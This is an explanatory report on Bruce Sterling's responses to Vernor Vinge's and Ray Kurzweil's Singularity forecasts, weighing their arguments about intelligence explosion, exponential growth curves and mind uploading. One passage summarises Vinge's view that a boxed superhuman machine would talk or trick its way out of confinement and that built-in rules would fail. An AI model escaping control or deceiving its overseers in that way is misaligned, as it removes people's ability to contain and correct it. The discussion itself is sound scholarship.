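# Bruce Sterling's responses to Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil on the technological Singularity

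## What Vinge and Kurzweil claimed, and when Sterling answered

The technological Singularity is a predicted point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and people can no longer foresee what comes next. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the idea its modern form between 1983 and 1993. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, brought it to a mass readership in 2005 and predicted that the Singularity would occur in 2045. Bruce Sterling, also a science fiction writer, has argued since at least 2004 that the idea is good material for fiction but a bad forecast.

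Vinge (1944–2024) taught at San Diego State University until 2000. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, he made his name with *True Names* (1981), a novella with an early version of cyberspace, and his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) shared a Hugo Award. Kurzweil's early work on pattern recognition led to the flatbed scanner and the first reading machine for the blind, according to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, and he later built a synthesizer that could imitate orchestral instruments. Sterling (born 1954) edited *Mirrorshades* (1986), an anthology that helped define cyberpunk, science fiction about computer networks and the people who misuse them. His novel *Schismatrix* (1985) and its related stories, which SF Encyclopedia's *Sterling, Bruce* counts among his best work, are about a spacefaring humanity split over whether to remake itself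 through genetic engineering or machinery. He had been writing about posthumans for about twenty years when he began mocking people who expected to become posthuman.

### Vinge's argument

Vinge presented his essay in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. In the abstract of the copy that circulates as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he predicts that technology will be able to produce superhuman intelligence within thirty years and adds, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended."

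Vinge's argument in *Technological Singularity* (1993) starts with four ways that superhuman intelligence might arise. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and smarter than any person. A large network, together with its users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the pair counts as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain directly. Only one of these has to succeed, and Vinge gives their variety as a reason for confidence.

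The first three routes depend on better hardware, which had improved for decades along what Vinge called "an amazingly steady curve." He based his thirty-year prediction on that trend. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising results in thirty years for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He died in March 2024, more than six years before the end of that period.

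Natural selection tests a solution by letting animals live or die with it. People can simulate the test in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thinks that minds able to run such simulations at much higher speeds would leave humans as far behind as humans left the other animals, and would also use that speed to make still better minds.

This last step is the intelligence explosion, an idea Vinge takes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of the cleverest person. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and the better machine could do the same again, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first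 ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The argument relies mostly on the definition, which already includes skill at machine design. Good does not say in the passage whether each round of improvement would be as easy as the one before.

The book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* recounts that in 1962 Good also guessed that a computer able to design a better computer would exist by 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1965, before Vinge took up the forecast, Good had pushed it back, saying only that the ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century.

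Vinge disagrees with Good about the machine's docility. He says such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also differs from the mathematician John von Neumann, who, as Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958, spoke of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress going ever faster, whereas Vinge's Singularity depends on superhuman intelligence. Without it, Vinge expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", a phrase Sterling later used against him.

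Vinge concedes that the Singularity might never happen. Roger Penrose and John Searle had argued against the possibility of machine minds, and they might be right. Or single neurons might do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the hardware of 1992 could fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Then, Vinge says, hardware performance would start to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to improve it further, and no machine would ever wake up. Forecasters rarely describe what would happen if they were wrong, and because Vinge does, his essay is easier to argue with.

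Vinge thinks that if the Singularity is possible, nobody can stop it. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbids one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He also doubts that people could keep a superhuman machine safely shut in, as the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had proposed. He compares the machine to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, who over years of their own time would surely find a way to talk or trick their way out. He is equally doubtful about building rules into the machine, because rules strict enough to work would make it less able than an unrestricted rival, and competition would favor the rival.

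Vinge did not welcome this prospect. He names human extinction as one possible result and thinks there may be worse ones, such as a world that keeps minds of human ability as specialized components inside larger ones. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence, which he thought would be easier than building pure AI, would also be safer, but found that it might create "a rather sinister elite". He thinks people still have some freedom to set the initial conditions, but little idea of which actions would help. He writes that he would have preferred to look at these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty.

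The idea is about ten years older than the essay. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge describes a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". The Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco organization that promotes long-term thinking, dates the concept to both 1984 and the "early 1980s" on its page for Sterling's talk. This report uses Vinge's own date. Vinge later used the idea in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), whose characters come out of suspended animation to find that civilization has vanished.

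### Kurzweil's trend

Kurzweil adopted the term "Singularity" later than Vinge. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that machines would match people by 2029, but Fourmilab's *Books by Kurzweil, Ray* points out that the book contains no moment past which the future becomes incomprehensible. His 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, does include such a moment.

Kurzweil's argument in *The Singularity Is Near* is based on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that each generation of information technology helps engineers build the next, so the technology improves exponentially, doubling in power at regular intervals. He puts the doubling time at about a year, which would multiply its power by a thousand in ten years and a billion in thirty. He thinks the overall pace of technical change is also increasing, so that the twenty-first century will bring roughly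 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He says most forecasters miss this because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line.

Kurzweil has a good reply to the objection that nobody can predict inventions. Physicists cannot predict the path of one molecule in a gas, but they can predict the behavior of the whole gas very well. He argues that individual companies and standards likewise come and go unpredictably, while technology as a whole advances along a smooth line. Much of his case depends on whether technology resembles a gas in this respect, which is an open question.

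Kurzweil derived his dates from the curve. He estimated that a machine needs about 10 quadrillion calculations per second to do what a human brain does, and expected $1,000 to buy that much by 2020. The software would come from reverse-engineering the brain, with working models of all its regions by the mid-2020s. Together, the hardware and software would produce human-level AI by the end of that decade. In the book he predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires it to converse in text so well that nobody could tell it from a person. Meanwhile, tiny robots in the bloodstream would connect brains to computers, and by the 2030s most of a person's thinking would be nonbiological.

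Kurzweil calls all that "just the precursor". He says the Singularity itself comes when machine intelligence redesigns itself too fast for unenhanced people to follow. He sets it in 2045, a year in which he expects the world to create a billion times more intelligence than all humanity possessed in 2005. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how he reached that date and finds mostly an extrapolation of hardware trends, plus a guess at how much computation it would take to overturn human society.

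In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil keeps his dates of 2029 for the Turing test and 2045 for the Singularity, and reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005. He expected in 2005 that the software would come from studying the brain, but he now credits the breakthroughs in AI to better algorithms and large amounts of data. He also now uses "Singularity" for the vast expansion of human intelligence that comes from merging with AI, a merger he treated in 2005 as a step on the way. He thinks people will be able to keep up after all because they will be enhancing their own minds as it happens.

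### Where the two part

Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments overlap. Vinge also uses a hardware curve and writes at length about joining people to computers, and Kurzweil also includes Good's loop of self-redesign. But Vinge needs the curve only to estimate a date. He argues that a new kind of mind will end the human era, and that speed alone would not produce one. He asks whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Kurzweil rests his case on the curve itself. His book has more than forty graphs of it, and he traces the trend back through a century of computing and into biological evolution.

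They also disagree about how much anyone can know about life after the Singularity. Vinge says he has "only analogies to point to" when asked what happens a month or two afterward. Kurzweil replies that physicists have learned a good deal about black holes without visiting one. Vinge was uneasy about the Singularity, while Kurzweil looks forward to the end of disease, pollution and poverty. Kurzweil still takes the dangers seriously, especially engineered viruses, and wants more money spent on defenses. Neither man sees any use in relinquishment, the decision not to develop a dangerous technology. Vinge thinks competition makes it futile, while Kurzweil thinks it would forfeit the benefits and drive the work underground.

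A critic therefore needs different arguments against Vinge and Kurzweil. Showing that technological curves bend would seriously weaken Kurzweil's case, but would only delay the Singularity Vinge predicted. Vinge's case is more vulnerable to the objection that "intelligence" is too vague a word to support Good's syllogism, though Kurzweil could still cite his graphs in reply.

### What Sterling said, and when

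Sterling never wrote a treatise on the subject. His main dated statements are these:

- 2002: *Tomorrow Now*, a nonfiction book about the next fifty years. Shaviro (2003), in *Histories of the Future*, quotes a passage in which Sterling imagines life after a Singularity and decides that "the posthuman condition is banal". Shaviro reads the book as a refutation of Kurzweil, among others, though the lines he quotes do not name him.
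- 11 June 2004: a talk for the Long Now Foundation, Sterling's *The Singularity* (2004), with the subtitle "Your Future as a Black Hole". It is his fullest treatment, and it takes on Vinge by name.
- 6 March 2006: a speech at the Emerging Technology conference in San Diego, which Wordyard's *Sterling language* (2006) covered the same night. The text, Sterling's *Viridian Note 00459* (2006), is about everyday objects that people can track over the internet. It mentions neither the Singularity nor Vinge nor Kurzweil, and bears on them only through a complaint that "artificial intelligence" was a misleading name for what computers do.
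- January 2013: a four-paragraph answer to the question of what people should worry about, which the website Edge (2013) put to a large group of thinkers. Here Sterling names both men and dismisses the whole idea.

Sterling also kept a blog, *Beyond the Beyond*, at *Wired* for well over a decade, and he was still commenting on AI after AI image generators appeared. Boing Boing's *Cyberpunk legend Bruce Sterling tackles the rise of artificial intelligence* pointed readers to one such piece.

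Sterling's 2004 talk cannot be a reply to Kurzweil's book, which came out more than a year later, in the autumn of 2005. Sterling may well have had Kurzweil's earlier writing in mind when he joked about people who trust a smooth line on a graph, since Kurzweil's 1999 book already included the law of accelerating returns, but this is a guess. Sterling's only direct remarks on Kurzweil in these four statements are from 2013 and consist of a couple of sentences about Kurzweil taking a job at Google.

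The exact wording of Sterling's talk is also uncertain. People usually quote it from *Bruce Sterling* (Brand, 2004), a summary that Stewart Brand, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, published three days later. Brand mixes quotation with paraphrase, and even the words he puts in quotation marks may not be exact. He has von Neumann saying that technological change becomes "mind-boggling", a word that does not appear in the passage from Ulam that Vinge reprints. Sterling may have been paraphrasing aloud, or Brand may have been writing from notes. Sterling's later writing supports some of the paraphrase. Brand reports without quotation marks the remark that the Singularity "has no business model", and nine years later Sterling wrote almost exactly those words for Edge.

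A summary is a less reliable guide to a talk's emphasis than to its wording. One listener, writing in MetaFilter's *One for the Copper Tops* (2004), thought the talk's key point was that a Singularity would need a great many people and institutions to let it happen. Brand's summary gives that point much less prominence than the jokes. A surviving recording, *Bruce Sterling on The Singularity*, runs for an hour and sixteen minutes, many times the length of the page that most people quote.

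## Sterling's praise for Vinge and his case against the idea

Sterling attacked the Singularity in 2004 but praised Vinge. According to Brand, he said Vinge had done a great thing, because the Singularity had proved to be such a rich idea. Sterling said that in science fiction it is more important to be "fruitfully mistaken than dully accurate", which is why he and Vinge were science fiction writers and not scientists. In his answer for Edge (2013), he still calls Vinge's 1993 essay "remarkably interesting" in the first sentence, then starts dismissing its idea in the second.

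### Good fiction, bad forecast

The compliment makes sense only if fiction and forecasting succeed in different ways. Sterling (2011) explained the difference in *On Radical Evolution*, a talk to ethnographers who work for businesses. Science fiction writers, he said, want readers to think "I never thought of it that way before", an effect that critics call cognitive estrangement. The new thought may or may not have anything to do with reality, and Sterling compared the technique to a stage magician palming a coin.

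As a futurist, Sterling sorts what people say about a technology into melodrama, policy problems and what will probably happen. In robotics, the melodrama is the android husband, and the likely outcome is a cheap vacuum cleaner that runs on Google's servers and catches rats. In computing, the melodrama is artificial intelligence, because "science fiction writers always try to construe technologies as dramatic actors". He had made much the same point in January 2003 on the WELL, an early online community, where he called fictional robots a dramatization of automation and said that the factory robots that make real money are basically one giant arm and a couple of cameras.

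Sterling also joked about how useful the Singularity is to novelists. In the 2004 recording, he says a writer can explain anything by announcing that a singularity blew through and left pieces of itself wandering around, bending the plot like "the Gods on the plains of Troy". He calls it a source of "plot coupons", devices that exist to move a story along. A listener transcribed this passage for ArtLung's *Science Fiction Definition via Bruce Sterling*.

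Vinge had found the idea more of an obstacle. His 1993 essay describes writers who tried to extrapolate honestly and ran into "an opaque wall across the future". In comments he added to the essay ten years later, Vinge said that he and his colleagues had "a bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines were possible or for keeping them out of the plot. His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge, 2005) cites Sterling's story "Maneki Neko" in connection with the possibility that the internet itself comes to life.

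None of this counts against Vinge's forecast, because an idea can be useful to novelists and also true. Novelists used space travel as a plot device before it became an industry, for example. Sterling needs separate arguments to show that Vinge was wrong.

### The undefined word

Sterling's first argument, made in 2004, is that the Singularity, like most paradoxes, comes from a problem with definitions, in this case "sci-fi handwaving" around "this magic term 'intelligence'". He said that anyone who fails to define their terms can easily "divide by zero and reach infinite exponential speed".

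The joke refers to a familiar algebra trick that starts with two equal numbers, *a* = *b*. Multiplying both sides by *a* and subtracting *b*² gives *a*² − *b*² = *ab* − *b*². Factoring both sides gives (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) = *b*(*a* − *b*), and cancelling (*a* − *b*) leaves *a* + *b* = *b*, so two equals one. The error is easy to miss. Cancelling (*a* − *b*) means dividing by zero, which is not allowed.

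Sterling suspects a similar hidden step in the intelligence explosion. The argument treats intelligence as a quantity that a machine can use to make more of it. If nobody has defined that quantity, the runaway growth may follow from the word "intelligence" rather than from anything known about machines. He also guesses that clever people miss the problem because they think that "if we smart guys were more like we already are, we'd be godlike". He may be right about some of them, but their motives don't affect whether the argument works.

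In *Emerging Technology 2006*, Sterling (2006) went further, saying that computers are not smart "in any useful sense of that term" and do not think or know things. He blamed engineers for calling them "thinking machines" before anyone knew what they would be good for. He preferred the French word *ordinateur*, roughly "a thing that puts in order", because computers turned out to be very good at linking, ranking and sorting. He guessed that with that word, the industry might have produced Google in about 1980.

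Sterling illustrated this with two imaginary start-ups that both need a cheap supplier. One owns Alan Turing's disembodied head in a box, which thinks hard about the problem and delivers a brilliant mathematics lecture. The other uses Google and finds a supplier in ten seconds. Sterling anticipates the objection that Turing's head might invent Google, and answers that a couple of graduate students invented it without him.

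That answer is a weak reply to Good and Vinge, who were interested in what the head would invent next, especially whether it could build a better head. The 2006 claim also fits badly with the 2004 one. If "intelligence" is too vague to support a prediction that machines will have a lot of it, it's also too vague to support a confident statement that they have none. Sterling could say that he meant the everyday sense of the word in 2006, but that would give him a definition that Vinge could use too.

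A better reply to the 2004 argument is to leave the word out. Suppose a machine that can do AI research takes two years to design a better one, and each later machine needs half as long as the one before. The design times are 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on, and however many generations follow, the total stays below four years. More generally, if the first design takes *T* years and each later one takes a fixed fraction *r* of the time of the last, the total approaches *T*/(1 − *r*) whenever *r* is less than one. If *r* is exactly one, improvement goes on at a steady pace. If *r* is greater than one, each step takes longer and the process bogs down. (The formula does divide by zero when *r* is one, but that is a case with no runaway.)

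This argument needs no theory of intelligence, only a number for how much AI speeds up AI research, which researchers can at least try to measure. The runaway depends on *r* staying below one for many generations, while the problems get harder and the experiments still take time. No real process would keep that up forever, but Vinge doesn't need it to. In his 2005 talk, fifteen months after Sterling's, he describes a singularity as a place where some regularity breaks down, "Not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". His notes list one of Sterling's stories but don't mention Sterling's 2004 talk.

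Sterling's complaint has more force against the word "Singularity". In a 1998 collection, *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, one contributor who took the idea seriously pointed out that people use the term for at least three claims: that progress will become extremely fast, that superintelligence will arrive, and that nobody can predict what follows. Vinge seems to believe all three, but the first two could be true and the third false. The contributor rejected the third claim and thought it a mistake to include unpredictability in the definition, because people who believe that nothing can be known about the aftermath have no reason to try to improve it. Even if AI research measurably sped up, much of Vinge's forecast would therefore remain unproved, including his claim that machines will surpass people at everything.

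### A world that still made sense

Sterling also called the Singularity "an end-of-history notion" that, like most such notions, was showing its age. He said in mid-2004 that it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible. He added that computer networks had accelerated wildly but water networks had not, and that the world faced a shortage of water.

Sterling's observation that the world still made sense came too early to test Vinge's dates, since the window of 2005 to 2030 would not open for another six months. Vinge had called the dates still reasonable in 2003, and he stood by them again at an AI conference (Vinge, 2010). He also expected the event to be sudden, perhaps surprising even the researchers who set it off, so under his theory the world should still have made sense when Sterling spoke.

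The objection about water pipes is more interesting. Vinge can correctly reply that his argument needs rapid progress in only one field, and that uneven change beforehand is compatible with a break later. The pipes also matter after the break, though. A superhuman engineer might design a better water system in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to dig up the streets. Another contributor to the 1998 collection similarly argued that nothing works perfectly, and that whoever passed through a Singularity would still need supplies and have to deal with everyone left behind.

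This is a reason to expect a slower transition, and Vinge allowed for one. In his 2003 comments, he distinguishes a "hard takeoff", in which superhuman minds take control within a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff" that lasts decades or even more than a century. Sterling's water networks count against a hard takeoff but hardly at all against a soft one. His own picture of the future is fairly close to a soft takeoff. In the 2011 talk, he says that radical change will come as a series of odd hairline cracks in the human condition, not as "a sci-fi singularity". His example is an Italian political scandal that he attributes to potency drugs and digital wiretaps, neither of which anyone had thought of as posthuman. Unlike Sterling, Vinge expects a slow transition to end with minds greater than ours.

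Sterling then named three earlier developments that resembled a Singularity: the atomic bomb, LSD and computer viruses. The bomb was sudden and changed the world, and people hoped it would begin a new era. LSD made its users feel that the world had changed, and computer viruses multiply exponentially. By 2004, he said, LSD was nearly gone, and the bomb had turned out to be bad for us and had become one of many tools and problems. Brand's summary doesn't record what he thought had happened to the viruses.

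The examples show that an invention can be sudden, feel like a revelation or grow exponentially without ending the human era. But none of the three could improve itself. A bomb doesn't design a better bomb, LSD didn't make its users better chemists, and a virus's copies are no cleverer than the original. Vinge's argument relies on self-improvement to distinguish the Singularity from earlier inventions, so precedents without it are weak evidence about that part of his argument.

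Vinge preferred other comparisons. In 2005 he listed fire, agriculture and the printing press, but thought the rise of humans among the animals was perhaps the closest. Five years later he suggested that the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago, might be closer still. He set aside the Industrial Revolution because people remained the most intelligent players after it. If his comparison is right, Sterling's talk of absorption is irrelevant, because the other animals never absorbed us. But Vinge can't show that it is right without first showing that superhuman machines are coming, which is the point in dispute.

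Sterling and Vinge also disagreed about whether the world had adapted to nuclear weapons. Sterling wrote in the 2003 discussion that a full nuclear exchange was no longer very likely and that people had exaggerated the danger even during the Cold War. Vinge thought people had forgotten how narrowly the world escaped nuclear war between 1970 and 1990, when governments could have fired tens of thousands of warheads within days.

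### Boredom after the Singularity

Sterling thought in 2004 that even if a Singularity happened, people living afterwards wouldn't feel that they were "post" anything and would find most of their world banal. He also thought that there would be several singularities on different schedules, that they would keep coming, and that everyone would still die.

Sterling had thought for some time that no change can stay astonishing for long, because people get used to the world they grow up in. In the passage from *Tomorrow Now* that Shaviro quotes, he goes on to say that posthumans will be "just as bored and frustrated as humans ever were". In the 2003 discussion he applied the same idea to catastrophes. After a holocaust of unimaginable size, he said, somebody still wakes up the next morning and has to find breakfast, and children are born who feel no attachment to the old way of life.

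Shaviro reports the example Sterling uses to support the idea of repeated singularities, in which parents pay for a genetic upgrade and find that they have Windows 95 children in a Windows XP world. Any superhuman would become outdated in the same way when the next version came out.

This is convincing as psychology, but Vinge can accept most of it. He claims that we can't foresee life after the Singularity, just as a flatworm can't imagine opera. Sterling is describing how that life will feel to the people living it, and they could be bored by it even if we can't foresee it. Sterling also assumes that those people will resemble us enough to be bored. Vinge doubted it. Even in the best future he could describe in 1993, a mind that lived indefinitely would have to keep growing, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could have with the person it used to be.

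Sterling and Vinge are closer on the number of singularities. Vinge said in 2010 that several routes to superhuman intelligence were advancing at once and might all succeed. He also saw that the first new minds to arrive might block the rest, which could prevent Sterling's endless series.

### The glut of technical riches

Sterling argued against the Singularity using a test from Vinge's own essay. Vinge had written that without superhumanity "we would get a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Sterling replied in 2004 that this "sounds like a great description of the current historical epoch". In 2013 he repeated the point more firmly, saying that we are getting what Vinge predicted would happen without a Singularity.

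The quotation is accurate except for a missing "the" in the sentence before it, but in the essay it is a parenthetical aside in a passage where Vinge distinguishes his idea from von Neumann's. In the version written for NASA, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) cites Gunther Stent's 1969 book *The Coming of the Golden Age: A View of the End of Progress* in that aside. So the glut was Vinge's shorthand for a future in which progress ends and people have more technology than they know what to do with.

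Sterling's inference from Vinge's claim doesn't work. Vinge said that there will be a glut if no superhuman intelligence comes, not that a glut can occur only if none is coming. A world heading for a Singularity could easily accumulate technology faster than people absorb it, so the glut of 2004 or 2013 would be equally consistent with a Singularity or with none. Sterling would need to show that the technology would never be absorbed, which is hard to establish after eleven years, or even twenty.

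Vinge later explained the glut in a way that makes it look more like a symptom of acceleration. In February 2007 he spoke in the same Long Now series as Sterling. His notes, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), include what he calls Edelson's Law, that the number of important insights people fail to make grows exponentially. He blamed this on progress too rapid for merely human minds to keep up with, and thought people might begin to catch up if it slowed. By that account, a world without a Singularity could eventually absorb some of its riches, which is nearly the opposite of what he wrote in 1993.

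Vinge began the talk by saying that he still expected a Singularity, though the talk's title sounds like a concession to Sterling. In his notes he calls the Singularity the most likely "non-catastrophic" outcome. The Long Now Foundation's summary, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), leaves out that qualification and makes him sound more confident than he was.

Vinge then asked what might go wrong, and suggested that software would be the problem. Engineers would never learn to write programs that made full use of the hardware. Huge projects would fail so badly that no amount of money could hide it, demand for faster chips would fall, and manufacturers would stop improving them even though physics allowed further progress. He called this the Age of Failed Dreams and pictured nerds in old people's homes in 2040, asking where the Singularity was.

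Vinge had already given the problem a half-joking formula in his 2003 comments, where he called it the strongest argument against the Singularity and admitted that he had missed it in 1993. Under this formula, the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. If hardware doubles every two years, its logarithm rises by the same fixed amount every two years. Exponential growth in hardware then produces only linear growth in what computers can do, rather than runaway growth.

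This is a better objection than most of Sterling's because it specifies which step would fail and what the signs of that failure would be. Vinge made it in 2003, before Sterling's talk, and in his 2007 notes he concedes nothing about the definition of intelligence, the atomic bomb or the boredom of posthumans. He and Sterling agree only that powerful hardware might accumulate without leading to anything superhuman.

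In 2013 Sterling told readers to "Be not afraid", since no Singularity was coming. Vinge, by contrast, thought that without one humanity's chances of surviving the century might get worse, because environmental threats and nuclear weapons would remain. He sketched three long-term futures without a Singularity. One ends in nuclear war and extinction. In another, population settles at around three billion and everyone prospers. The third, which he thought the most plausible, is a cycle in which civilization repeatedly collapses and recovers, and the heroes are archaeologists who dig through old software for lost tools.

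## Exponential curves, mind uploading and the claim that it is not happening

In his 2004 talk, Sterling compared believers in the Singularity to people who write computer viruses: a loose association, passionate and basically gentle. He imagined them explaining that they needn't motivate voters, raise money or win over the press because "we've got a mathematician's smooth line on a 2D graph". The joke was mostly about politics, because if the line guarantees the future, nobody has to organize for it.

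Kurzweil is an odd person to accuse of idleness, since he has founded one company after another. In *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, the novelist Cory Doctorow quotes him calling for a hundred-billion-dollar program to defend against engineered viruses. But the joke also raises the question of how much anyone can infer from a smooth line about where it goes next.

Sterling had once expected exponential growth to continue, at least for hardware. In *Science or Fiction*, a talk to designers ten years earlier, Sterling (1994) accepted that chips would double in power about every eighteen months, and said that the physical limits of computing were "receding faster than we can pursue them". (The text's host received it through a mailing list and hadn't verified it.) If engineers couldn't build a bigger chip, Sterling said, they could link up a hundred chips, or a million.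 He still thought that "no revolution continues forever", but he expected the limits to come from people, markets, software patents and viruses.

### What a smooth line can show

Suppose three quantities all start at 1, with a growth rate of 0.1 a year. The first grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. The second follows a logistic curve, or S-curve, which starts almost the same way but slows as it approaches a ceiling of 10. The third grows hyperbolically, which means its percentage growth is proportional to its size, so x = 1/(1 − 0.1t), where t is the number of years.

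| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 10 | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.3 | infinite |
| 50 | 148 | 9.4 | no meaning |

By year 10 the logistic is about 15 percent below the exponential, but forecasters could easily miss the gap because they don't know the true rate and have to estimate it from the same data. An exponential with a rate of 0.084 matches the logistic at the start and at year 10, and is never off by as much as 2 percent in between. At year 50 it gives 67, about seven times the correct figure. A higher ceiling is even harder to detect. With a ceiling of 1,000, the logistic at year 10 is within a fifth of one percent of the original exponential, which will pass 1,000 in year 70, a level the logistic never reaches.

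Only the hyperbola has a mathematical singularity, a date at which the quantity becomes infinite. An exponential is finite at every date. It doesn't have a point where it takes off either, because where its graph seems to bend depends on the scale of the axes. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) says that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large", though he also writes of a "nearly vertical phase", which an exponential doesn't have. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, a reply to the writer Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) explained more clearly that the metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, and not to a point of infinity. Sterling's remark about dividing by zero therefore doesn't apply to Kurzweil's curve.

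It comes closer to fitting the reasoning behind the curve. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power. Together, these assumptions give an ordinary exponential. If spending on computers also rises exponentially, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, which he calls "double" exponential growth.

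Kurzweil considers his assumption of proportionality conservative, because one innovation usually multiplies the effect of another. If he's right, and each added unit of knowledge W multiplies computing power V by the same factor, we can write V = e^W. If W grows by 0.1V a year, then V = 1/(1 − 0.1t), which is the hyperbola in the table, and computing power becomes infinite in ten years. No real machine can do that, so the multiplying has to weaken at some point, but a graph of past computers can't show where.

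### When one technology levels off

Theodore Modis, a physicist turned business forecaster, argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that every natural process that looks exponential turns out to be an S-curve. He estimates that growth after the supposed "knee" of Kurzweil's curve will be only about ten times the growth before it.

Kurzweil's theory already includes S-curves. He agrees that each technology levels off, but says that another then takes over and keeps the overall trend exponential. His main evidence is a graph of 49 calculators and computers, which runs from the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He expected engineers to stop shrinking transistors by 2019 at the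 latest and to start building circuits in three dimensions. He thinks innovation differs from a population of rabbits, which grows in a new habitat until the food runs out, because each generation of tools helps to make the next. He doesn't expect the physical limits of matter and energy to constrain the trend before the twenty-second century.

This is a serious reply, and it makes Modis's general rule much less decisive. But in his answer to Kelly, Kurzweil says that a forecaster may extend a straight line on such a graph only after making sure that the technologies needed to continue it are available and "will not saturate". The forecast therefore needs a separate argument that the next technology will arrive on time, and the historical support for that is four successful transitions between technologies in a single field.

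Other fields have not kept improving in this way. Passenger aircraft got faster for half a century, and jets replaced propellers just when Kurzweil's pattern would require it, yet today's airliners fly no faster than those of the 1960s. Computing may be better suited than aviation to endless replacement of one technology by another, since there are many ways to process information and only a few to push a cabin through air. But that argument rests on physics and engineering rather than on the graph.

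Kurzweil also has charts that run from the origin of life to the invention of the computer, with the gaps between milestones getting shorter. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, objects that Kurzweil picked the milestones arbitrarily and that nobody can measure "technological change" on one uniform scale, though he accepts that one can plot microprocessor speeds. The two men are closer on the use of these charts than Pigliucci's tone suggests. When the journalist Kevin Drum extended one of them into the future, Kurzweil called the result "utterly invalid" and said that such charts show only that change has sped up.

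Kurzweil's hardware forecast can be checked, unlike his milestones. According to the formula he fitted to twentieth-century machines in 2001, computing power per dollar should have increased about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. In his 2024 sequel he reports an 11,200-fold increase, which works out to a doubling every sixteen or seventeen months. That is still very fast exponential growth, but double exponential growth requires the doubling time to keep shrinking from the one year he gave in 2001, and by his own figures it has lengthened.

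Growth in computing power is also a poor guide to how people will use it. Pigliucci cites Kurzweil's 2005 prediction that by 2010 computers would disappear into clothing and write images directly onto the retina. Chips kept improving, but people carried them in phones instead.

### Copying a mind

Kurzweil hopes the exponential curve will lead to mind uploading, the copying of a brain's contents and workings into a computer, where the person is said to continue. In 2001 he called it "downloading" and described two ways to collect the data. Technicians could freeze a dying person's brain, cut it into very thin layers and record every neuron, every connection and the concentration of chemicals at each synapse. Alternatively, from about 2030, billions of robots the size of blood cells could travel through a living brain's capillaries and scan it from inside. A computer would then use thousands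 of trillions of bytes of data to recreate the whole arrangement, including the person's memories.

He distinguishes uploading from scanning brains to learn how they work, which wouldn't require copying any one person's connections. He also thinks an uploaded person would need some kind of body, because "a disembodied mind will quickly get depressed."

On whether an upload would be the same person, Kurzweil told Doctorow that a good enough copy would pass a "Ray Kurzweil Turing Test", meaning that nobody who talked to it could tell it from him. He also said that he was made of completely different particles from those of a week earlier. In the 2001 essay, he suggests that what lasts is a pattern, like the shape water makes as it flows around rocks in a stream.

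Kurzweil then raises the best objection to his own view. Suppose the technicians scan him while he sleeps, then wake him and tell him that the copy works perfectly and they no longer need his old brain. He would protest. The copy has his pattern and remembers his childhood in Queens, but he is still lying there, and he might never have known it existed. If the copy isn't Kurzweil while the original is alive, it's hard to see how killing the original could turn it into him.

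The usual reply is that the brain could be replaced gradually. Mark Gubrud, who writes about technology and war, recounts the version in the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. A robot surgeon models a few neurons at a time, checks that the simulation predicts their firing, and replaces them with it. The rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the patient notices nothing. Eventually the skull is empty and the patient, according to Moravec, has never lost consciousness.

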